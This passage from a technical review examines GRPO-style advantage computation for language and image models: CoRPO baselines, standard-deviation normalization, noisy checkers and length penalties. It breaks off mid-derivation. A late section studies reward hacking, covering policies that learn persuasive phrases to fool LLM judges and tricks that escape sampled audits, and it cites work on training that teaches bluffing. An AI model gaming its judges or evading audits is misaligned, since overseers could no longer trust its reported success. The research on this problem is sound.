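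The possible rewards were 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, and the coding runs used groups of eight. If all eight verdicts were wrong, seven must have scored −1 and one −2, which add up to −9, or eight times −1.125. The standard deviation of those rewards is 0.331. Dividing by it raises the advantage of each −1 verdict from +0.125 to about +0.38, and takes the −2 verdict from −0.875 to −2.65. (One score of 1, four of −1 and three of −2 would give the same mean, but with a standard deviation of 0.93, the wrong verdict would get only +0.13.)

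### Should training ever reinforce a failure?

Garg and colleagues consider tasks with an objective standard of correctness, such as picking the right solution from a pair. They say the rewards for these tasks are often uncalibrated, so the gap between two failing scores may not reflect a real difference in quality. For example, a language model acting as judge might give one wrong proof 3 out of 10 and another 4 for no good reason. They also assume that training should never give a failed answer a positive advantage. Centring does this whenever a failed answer scores above the group mean, so they conclude that the mean is the wrong baseline for these tasks.

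The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about failures is open to question. Developers use partial credit to reward progress before the model can succeed. If seven programs pass none of their tests and one passes half, the graded reward is meant to reinforce the one that passes half. Garg and colleagues limit their claim to uncalibrated rewards, so it doesn't rule out well-designed partial credit. But if the differences between failing scores mean nothing, the reward is flawed, and the simplest fix is to give every failure the same score.

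Their reward is 1 when the verifier prefers the right solution by three or four rating points and 0.5 when it prefers it by one or two. It is −1 for a tie or a preference for the wrong solution by up to two points, and −2 for a stronger wrong preference. If the verifier picks the right solution with probability $a$, the average reward is $1.5a - 1$ for a mild verdict (one or two points) and $3a - 2$ for a strong one (three or four). The mild verdict has the higher average whenever $a$ is below two thirds. The design of the reward therefore favours caution on hard questions, and the +0.125 trains the model towards it.

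Other work supports the idea that some failed answers are more useful for training than others, though not always in the way partial credit assumes. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, point out that some failed answers contain mostly sound reasoning and a slip at the end. They show the model its own failed answer, ask for a revision, and reward the revision if it is correct, without reinforcing the failed answer. With Qwen3-4B, this raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks to 64.4%, compared with 61.1% for GRPO with as many sampled answers per step. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near-misses are also more useful than random wrong answers as examples of what to avoid.

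### The CoRPO baseline

CoRPO, short for Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, replaces the group mean with

$$b = \max(c,\ \bar r)$$

While the group mean is below the threshold $c$, the baseline stays at $c$, and every failed answer gets a negative advantage. Once the mean reaches $c$, the baseline becomes the group mean, as in ordinary centring, and correct answers are compared with one another. In the verifier task, $c$ is 0. Garg and colleagues suggest setting $c$ near the nominal pass mark and near the policy's average reward on prompts of medium difficulty.

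They also want a higher baseline because the group mean falls below the policy's true average reward about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. The mean falls above the true average about as often, and they accept that the errors cancel on average. But they argue that inflated advantages do more harm, because they make the policy settle too early on answers it already favours.

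In the worked example, CoRPO raises the baseline from −1.125 to 0, which gives the seven milder verdicts an advantage of −1 and the worst one −2. All eight advantages fall by 1.125, so the gap between the two values is still 1. A constant shift like this does not change the expected on-policy update, so CoRPO does not stop the least-bad failure from becoming more likely on average.

To see this, suppose the policy always fails, giving a −1 verdict seven times in eight and a −2 verdict otherwise. Treat these as two outcomes, each with a logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. With a baseline of 0, sampling a −1 verdict lowers its own logit by $1 \times \frac18 = 0.125$. Sampling a −2 verdict raises the logit of the −1 verdict by $2 \times \frac78 = 1.75$, because the probability taken from one outcome goes to the other. The average change is

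$$\tfrac78(-0.125) + \tfrac18(1.75) \approx +0.109$$

With a baseline of −1.125, the average is also +0.109. The milder wrong verdict becomes more likely in both cases because its reward is higher than the policy's average.

When some answers succeed, CoRPO's baseline is no longer constant, but the expected update changes little. With groups of eight, raising an answer's reward by 1 raises its average CoRPO advantage by between 7/8 and 1, compared with 7/8 under centring. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists CoRPO among the methods that optimize the same objective as Dr. GRPO with a different baseline.

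### What a different baseline can change

CoRPO's average is almost the same but comes from different groups. If one verdict scores 1 and seven score −1, centring gives the success +1.75 and each failure −0.25, while CoRPO gives them +1 and −1. CoRPO learns less from a rare success, but it also learns from groups where every answer fails, by making all the sampled answers less likely, as the fixed advantage of +1 or −1 does.

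This makes the updates noisier on prompts where the policy usually fails. In the worked example, the sum of the squared advantages, a rough measure of noise, rises from 0.875 under centring to 11 under CoRPO.

Garg and colleagues also discarded unanimous groups in their experiment, as DAPO does. This makes no difference under centring, but under CoRPO a group of eight −1 scores would have contributed to the update. The table gives the size of the expected update, as a multiple of $\nabla p$, for groups of eight, using a simplified reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure and a threshold of 0.

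| Success rate | Centring | CoRPO without the filter | CoRPO with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

With the filter, CoRPO gives the hard prompt about 30% less weight relative to the medium one than centring does. This change to the training objective comes from combining the new baseline with a filter designed for the old one.

Making a sampled token less likely also slightly raises the logits of all other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. With centring, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so these side effects tend to cancel. In the CoRPO example the advantages sum to −9, so tokens the policy almost never samples get a small upward push. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which can turn a tiny but steady push into a full-sized step. Decugis and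 colleagues find that training biased towards penalizing failures therefore raises entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities over tokens. This can help a policy that has become too narrow, but a strong bias can make it forget useful behaviour.

A baseline can also change the expected update when the answers come from an older version of the policy, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over those answers is no longer zero. Lowering the baseline then adds a pull towards imitating the older policy, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains for AsymRE, a method from Meta that deliberately lowers it. CoRPO raises the baseline, which would push the policy away from those older answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the intuition for lowering it instead, which is that failures from another policy are not especially worth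 learning from. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that lowering the baseline raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.5% in a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, though the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

Clipping can also treat positive and negative advantages differently once the policy differs from the one that sampled the answers. But Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch, so neither clipping nor old data can explain CoRPO's results.

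These effects can be large in practice. Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems with pass/fail rewards, using answers up to 30 steps old. The model solved 29.4% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench v6 programming benchmark when trained without a baseline, and 37.4% when trained with the group mean as the baseline. The two methods have the same expected on-policy update, apart from a constant factor.

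### The verifier experiment

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier on 4,890 coding examples and, in separate runs, on 3,507 mathematics examples. In one early batch of GRPO training, 18% of the answers failed but still received a positive advantage, so this is not rare with this reward. The share of answers with the group mean as their baseline rose from about 30% early in CoRPO training to 80% as the model improved.

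They tested each model on its own subject and on the other one. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts and pass@16, the share of questions the model got right at least once in 16 attempts.

| Trained on → tested on | Average: GRPO | Average: CoRPO | Pass@16: GRPO | Pass@16: CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding → coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Coding → mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
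| Mathematics → mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics → coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns more transferable reasoning, but the differences are too small to establish this. The test sets contained 196 coding questions and 157 mathematics questions, so the gain in pass@16 from 88.8 to 90.1 amounts to two questions, and the gain from 83.4 to 83.9 amounts to one. Pass@16 is also an odd measure for a choice between two solutions, since a verifier that guessed at random would almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts. Average accuracy is more informative, and the gains on the subject not used in training were 1.5 and 0.2 points.

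The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. Turning off weight decay, an ordinary training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, had a larger effect than the choice of baseline. It raised CoRPO's pass@16 on coding from 83 to 89 after 200 steps. The methods differed most clearly halfway through training on code, when pass@16 on hard coding questions was 87.0 for GRPO and 75.6 for CoRPO. By the end the scores were 81.7 and 80.9. Garg and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, in which CoRPO leaves the hardest examples until later. The filter reduces the weight on hard prompts, which could produce the same pattern.

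### Training only on wrong answers

Garg and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can learn well from penalties alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, then trained separate models on only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. They used the 7,500 training problems in MATH and sampled eight answers to each. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is W-REINFORCE, which trains on both kinds of answer but gives the correct ones a tenth of their original weight.

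| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept more of the model's variety, which is reflected in the scores over 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalizing a token moves its probability to alternatives that were already likely, and that the penalties stop once the model stops making the mistake. Rewarding only correct answers keeps concentrating probability on the few solutions that the model happened to sample.

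The result is less surprising if the two methods are seen as using the same pass/fail reward with different baselines. Giving correct answers 0 and wrong ones −1 amounts to a baseline of 1, and training on correct answers alone amounts to a baseline of 0. In both cases, a correct answer's advantage is 1 higher than a wrong one's, so the expected on-policy update is the same, ignoring the averaging over answer length.

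The methods differ in noise. For a success rate $p$, the mean squared advantage is $1-p$ when learning only from wrong answers, $p$ when learning only from correct answers, and $p(1-p)$ when using the true success rate as the baseline. At $p = 0.75$, these are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.19. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH test problems per attempt before training, which favours learning from wrong answers. At $p = 0.05$, learning only from wrong answers is noisier, at 0.95 compared with 0.05 for correct answers only.

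Later results fit this pattern. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.7% on MATH500 after training on wrong answers alone, 70.3% on correct answers alone and 71.0% on both. On the logic puzzles in SynLogic, training on wrong answers alone left its score at the initial 1.5%, while correct answers alone raised it to 24.8% and both together to 42.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast on the puzzles. *Mirage or Method?* attributes the contrast to how well the task matches what the model can already do. The training method may also have contributed. The runs kept DAPO's other settings, and if those included standardized advantages, a wrong answer to a prompt with $p = 0.05$ had a weight of about −0.23, compared with +4.36 for a correct one.

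*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled characters when trained only on wrong answers, and it learned to guess the result without working through the problem when trained only on correct ones. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone, but not with W-REINFORCE. They note that their split into right and wrong answers depends on pass/fail rewards, so their study only weakly supports CoRPO's treatment of graded rewards.

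A milder emphasis on penalties has produced better results. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math when they gave positive advantages half the weight of negative ones. Decugis and colleagues doubled the negative advantages in their 7-billion-parameter programming model. Its accuracy fell from 37.4% to 35.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 but rose from 37.9% to 43.1% on the mathematics problems of AIME 2024. This pattern resembles CoRPO's, and the evidence has similar limits. The AIME scores have standard deviations of about five points, and the run with doubled penalties trained for twice as many steps. Decugis and colleagues advise starting with balanced advantages and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. CoRPO does nearly the reverse, since it penalizes failures most heavily at the start of training, when most groups fall below the threshold.

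## Dividing by a small standard deviation inflates tiny differences

The baseline determines which answers in a group get a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves those signs alone and changes the sizes. If every reward in a group grows by a positive factor $k$, the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so

$$\frac{k r_i - k\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(k r_1,\dots,k r_G)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

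Standardized advantages therefore depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards in a group, not on whether the best answer beat the worst by a whole point or a thousandth of a point.

Suppose a judge gives seven answers a score of 0.50 and an eighth a score of 0.51. The mean is 0.50125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the eighth answer, which is 0.00875 above the mean, gets an advantage of +2.65. A lone correct answer among eight gets the same advantage under a pass/fail reward. The table adds two groups of three answers, one with ten times the reward spread of the other.

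| Rewards in the group | Centred advantages | Standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0, one at 1 | −0.125 and +0.875 | −0.38 and +2.65 |
| Seven at 0.50, one at 0.51 | −0.00125 and +0.00875 | −0.38 and +2.65 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Gao and colleagues point out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close the rewards were.

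Inflating small differences can be useful. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, and their spread may vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. Standardizing puts all prompts on one scale, which helps if small differences on one prompt are as meaningful as large ones on another, but does harm if the small differences are mostly error.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels deliberate changes of scale. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes KAPPO, which multiplies pass/fail rewards by a factor chosen for each prompt. Standardizing removes this factor, so KAPPO needs advantages that are centred but not divided by the standard deviation. The coefficients that developers put on secondary rewards can cancel in the same way. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, describes a case where attempting a task earns only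 slightly more reward than the alternative. If every attempt in the group is valid, the rewards differ only by that small margin, and the division turns it into a large push towards attempting.

### The small constant in the denominator

The small constant $\varepsilon$ that GRPO software usually adds to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero, also limits the inflation, but only when the standard deviation is about as small as $\varepsilon$ itself. When one answer out of eight is ahead of the other seven by a gap $d$, its advantage is

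$$\frac{0.875\,d}{0.331\,d + \varepsilon}$$

| Gap $d$ | $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 2.64 | 2.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.0001 | 2.57 | 0.66 | 0.0009 |

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to recommend films, books and music, adds a constant of 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing. With that constant, the advantage falls to half its size only when the gap is about 0.0003, so a difference of 0.01 in a judge's score produces almost the full advantage. A constant as large as 0.1 would suppress the effect of such a small difference, but it would also move the calculation partway to plain centring.

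Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.0035 here and gives the eighth answer an advantage of +2.47 instead of +2.65. Regardless of the size of the rewards, the largest possible advantage in a group is $\sqrt{G-1}$ when the software divides by $G$ and $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ when it divides by $G-1$.

### Image generators and the "illusory advantage"

The clearest reports of harm come from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with a version of GRPO that adds randomness to generation so that one prompt yields eight different images. A reward model then scored each image separately. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, so their scores are close together, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the gaps. Wang, Li and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage".

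A consistent bias in the reward model adds up across prompts, whereas random scoring errors largely cancel because they push in different directions. If a reward model slightly prefers saturated colours, normalization gives the most saturated image in each group of otherwise similar images as large an advantage as if it were clearly better. Something close to this happened with HPSv2, a model trained to predict human preferences. The reward kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its failure came sooner, as the explanation predicts, but a comparison of two reward models is weak evidence because they also have different biases.

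The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A preference model picks the better image in each pair from the group, and each image's reward is the share of the other images it beats. Training then standardizes these win rates as usual. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new preference model, Wang, Li and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. They measured how well the images followed the prompts using their own benchmark, UniGenBench, and an older one, GenEval.

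| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise preference model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

According to the paper, win rates help by spreading the rewards more widely within a group. A wider spread cannot explain the improvement by itself, because standardizing removes any change in spread. If the comparisons rank eight images consistently and without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages run in equal steps from −1.53 to +1.53. Eight nearly identical images therefore get the same advantages as eight very different ones. Win rates do limit how far one outlying score can stand out, which may explain why the drift towards dark images was much weaker with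 win rates computed from the same scores. On UniGenBench, however, converting the scores to win rates brought only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over UnifiedReward scores. The rest came with the switch to a model that compares images directly, which may be more accurate for similar images.

The method tolerates some errors in the comparisons. When Wang, Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of them, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with eight images per prompt, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with sixteen, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

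They did not run an experiment without the division, which would have tested the explanation directly. They argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow the exploitation, since the policy would still be trained on an unreliable score. That would be true if every group had the same small spread. But in a batch with mixed spreads, shrinking the advantages only in near-tied groups lets the groups with real differences determine more of the update.

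### Keeping the size of the gap

The simplest way to avoid this inflation is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The answer that scored 0.51 then gets an advantage of +0.00875, a hundredth of what a lone correct answer gets. However, the advantages then depend on the scale of the reward. A judge that scores out of 100 instead of out of 1 produces advantages a hundred times larger, which can make updates unstable and makes any KL penalty relatively weaker.

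Dividing by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch, while still subtracting each group's own mean, avoids this problem. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the answer that scored 0.51 gets +0.03 and a lone correct answer gets +2.9, so the hundredfold difference remains and the units cancel. This works only if rewards vary enough elsewhere in the batch, since a batch made up entirely of near-ties also has a small standard deviation.

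Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, use a batch-wide standard deviation and go further. They start from CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches its caption. Four images with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 get the same standardized advantages as four with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Centring restores the tenfold difference, but they consider this too little when small gaps are mostly noise. Their method, SLAS, sets the advantage to

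$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta_i = r_i - \bar r$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a gap one tenth the size produces an advantage one hundredth the size. On FLUX.1-dev, SLAS reached 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO, a standard adaptation of GRPO to image generators. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. Because both the divisor and the exponent differ in these comparisons, the exponent's separate effect is unknown. Raising gaps to a power also favours answers far above the mean, so training no longer maximizes the average reward, and one large scoring mistake affects training more than it would under centring.

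*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus random noise and argues that dividing by the standard deviation harms training when the noise is large compared with the true differences within a group. The researchers trained a language model on open-ended requests with a learned reward model and removed only the division. The model then won more comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test answer quality, and gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference, as expected if noise causes the harm.

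### Reward variance and gradient noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put a number on the noise. They study agents that act over several turns, where the same actions can earn different rewards by chance. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of this chance element on a given prompt, and $V$ the total variance of the rewards that the policy earns on it. If the training divides by the true standard deviation $\sqrt V$, then the mean squared error of a gradient estimated from $G$ answers is at least

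$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|^2$$

If the variance due to chance, $\sigma^2$, is fixed, this floor grows in proportion to $1/V$ as the reward variance $V$ shrinks. The floor is bounded because $V$ includes $\sigma^2$ and so is never smaller than it. With centred advantages, the same reasoning gives a floor with $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma^2/V$.

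Suppose chance contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rewards on each of two prompts. On the first, real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, and $\sigma^2/V$ is 0.027. On the second, they have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the ratio is 0.86, about 32 times as high. If advantages were only centred, the noise floor would be the same on both prompts, other things being equal. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the signal in the second prompt's gradient as much as the noise, so the balance between them doesn't change within that prompt. The harm comes from averaging the two prompts, because the second now has as much influence as the first even though its answers barely differ in quality.

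Wang, Gui and colleagues connect low reward variance to what they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the problem. Their main explanation assumes that advantages are centred but not divided by the standard deviation. The reward gradient is then weak on low-variance prompts, so the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness dominate the update. With standardized advantages, the reward gradient on these prompts is noisy rather than weak. In both cases they recommend leaving out the low-variance prompts. Their filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the sum of these variances.

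They tested the filter on four tasks with Qwen2.5-3B: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), MetaMathQA (math questions) and Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic). Each cell gives the best success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
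| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Apart from PPO's gain on FrozenLake, the large gains are on Sokoban, where the reward gives 10 points for a solution, one for each box in place, and −0.1 for each action. If every attempt fails without placing a box, the rewards differ mainly in the penalty for actions taken, and standardizing turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gained nothing from the filter on Sokoban, which fits the explanation because it already gives near-ties little weight. But PPO, which doesn't standardize within groups either, gained the most, so the filter must also help in other ways. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since filtered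 training on Sokoban reached 23.6% instead of 28.9% in a second comparison, from the same unfiltered score of 12.9%.

A more direct test split the Sokoban prompts at each step into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The models trained on the two higher-variance quarters reached 21.1% and 19.5%, and those trained on the two lower-variance quarters reached 10.7% and 11.0%.

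The filter works poorly when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards useful prompts almost at random. Wang, Gui and colleagues give this explanation for GRPO's losses on FrozenLake (3 points in the table and 5 in another configuration). The filter also stopped helping when they made 80% or more of FrozenLake's moves random. Chance raises variance just as real differences do, so a high-variance prompt is not necessarily informative. Under a pass/fail reward, low variance mostly means a prompt is very hard or very easy. A group with one success in eight has a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an even split, so the filter tends to drop rare successes first.

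DAPO's filter avoids that drawback because it removes only groups whose scores are all identical. It would therefore keep the group with seven scores of 0.50 and one of 0.51.

### One vote among forty

Sometimes the noise comes from the way developers construct the reward. Li and colleagues trained models on requests for recommendations from Reddit, where each request for films gets replies from 5.3 people on average. The earlier method, Rank-GRPO, makes each reply a separate training example and rewards the model's lists only for titles in that reply. A good list can therefore score well or badly depending on which reply the software drew. In one of Li and colleagues' models, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages.

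Averaging the reward over all the replies removes the accident but creates fractional rewards. Suppose that 40 people replied and that one list out of eight includes a title that one of them named. Its reward is 1/40 and the others get 0, yet after standardizing it has the same advantage as a list with a title that all 40 named. Li and colleagues prove that the division can amplify one person's vote by as much as the number of people who replied. Pass/fail rewards limit the effect, because the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5, a factor of 1.51. (The range widens to a factor of about four in groups of 64.)

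Li and colleagues therefore chose a reward of 1 for any title that at least one person named and 0 for all others. With Qwen3.5-2B, this raised the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's 20 recommendations from 21.0% to 22.5%. The averaged reward also reached 22.5%, but only 22.0% with a batch-wide standard deviation, so the inflated votes did no visible harm in that test. In an earlier run on Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked the other runs' controls on list length, training with the averaged reward and the group's standard deviation diverged after about 850 steps. Given these results, they describe the amplification as a worst case, not the usual outcome.

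### Mistaken verdicts from a checker

Errors in pass/fail rewards are harder to deal with, because a mistaken verdict creates a large gap instead of a small one. Suppose all eight answers are wrong but the checker passes one of them. That answer gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. Centring alone would still give it +0.875, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation would leave it large, and a variance filter would keep the group.

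Such groups need not be rare. If a model never solves a problem and the checker passes 2% of wrong answers, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one false pass. Every reward-driven update on that problem then comes from the checker's mistakes. If all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, though, these updates add noise but on average don't push the model toward any particular wrong answer.

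Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows when the model sometimes succeeds. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In large groups, the average standardized advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that pass. If $J$ is positive, training raises the success rate, and if $J$ is negative, training lowers it. In their idealized model, any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect checker, and the errors only affect how long it takes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial checking errors, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

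Dividing by the standard deviation makes the slowdown depend on the success rate. Take a checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. With centred advantages, the expected update is 70% of what a perfect checker would produce, at any success rate. With standardized advantages, it is also 70% at a success rate of 0.5, but only 36% at 0.05, because the false passes increase the standard deviation.

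El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach the less reassuring conclusion that training with errors ends at a lower success rate. Their result differs because they include a KL penalty. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not the pull towards the reference model, so the two balance before the success rate gets as high. By their formula, the drop is small at common settings. With the original KL weight of 0.04 and a very poor checker that passes 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, the success rate on a problem would still rise from 20% to about 97%.

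They also estimate a reward model's two error rates and use them to correct the update. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming compared with using the same reward model without the correction. The usual correction for noisy labels subtracts the false-pass rate from each reward and divides by $J$. Standardizing the rewards afterward would cancel both steps, so this kind of correction has to come after standardization.

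Both analyses assume that errors are random among right answers and among wrong ones, but real errors often follow a pattern. El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges accept wrong solutions because of persuasive phrases, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. A policy can learn to produce such phrases, which raises the false-pass rate during training, possibly until $J$ is no longer positive.

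A better but more expensive checker can catch such tricks, but developers may be able to run it on only a random sample of answers. The standard statistical remedy is to divide each correction by the probability that an answer is checked, which makes the corrections right on average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation stops this from working. However large the penalty on a caught answer, its advantage in a group of eight cannot fall below −2.47, and every other answer gets about +0.35, including tricks that were not caught.

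The paper gives an example with four tricks and four honest failures. Without any checks, the advantages of the tricks add up to +0.468 per answer in the group, so training reinforces them. Checking every answer changes this to −0.468. Checking a random sample and scaling up the penalties gives +0.016, so training still does not discourage the tricks. The paper instead checks whole groups at random, computes the standardized advantages with and without the corrected verdicts, and scales up the difference between them. Because this scaling comes after the division by the standard deviation, the division no longer cancels it.

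## How secondary rewards take over when answers tie on the main one

Developers often add a shaping term to the main reward, such as a bonus for brevity or correct formatting. They multiply it by a small coefficient so that correctness still matters most. But if all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the shaping term is the only part of the reward that varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient.

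Let the reward be $r_i = c_i + \lambda s_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s_i$ is the secondary score and $\lambda$ is its coefficient. When every $c_i$ is the same, subtracting the group mean removes it, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda \operatorname{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\operatorname{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

When answers tie on the main reward, the scale invariance from the previous section applies to the shaping term alone. Suppose four wrong answers are 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long, and the shaping term subtracts $\lambda$ for every thousand tokens.

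| Length of wrong answer | Centred, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Centred, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Standardized, either $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.03 | +0.003 | +1.34 |
| 600 | +0.01 | +0.001 | +0.45 |
| 800 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
| 1,000 | −0.03 | −0.003 | −1.34 |

If the 600-token and 1,000-token answers had been correct, the coefficient $\lambda = 0.1$ would have kept the effect of length small. Their standardized advantages would have been +1.04 and +0.96, a gap of 0.08. In the all-wrong group, the gap between the same two lengths is 1.79, about 22 times as large.

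By the Big-Math estimate, 44% of groups of eight answers are all correct or all wrong. With a length penalty, almost all of these groups produce full-sized advantages that depend only on length. The penalty's coefficient affects the size of these advantages only when the penalty's spread within the group is as small as the constant in the normalization denominator.

### A length penalty when every answer is correct

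Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, worked out the case of an easy prompt. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and $1 - \alpha f$ for a correct one, where $f$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are correct, the rewards lie between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Suppose they are spread evenly over that range. Their mean is $1 - \alpha/2$, and the standard deviation of a uniform distribution of width $\alpha$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer, with a reward of 1, gets

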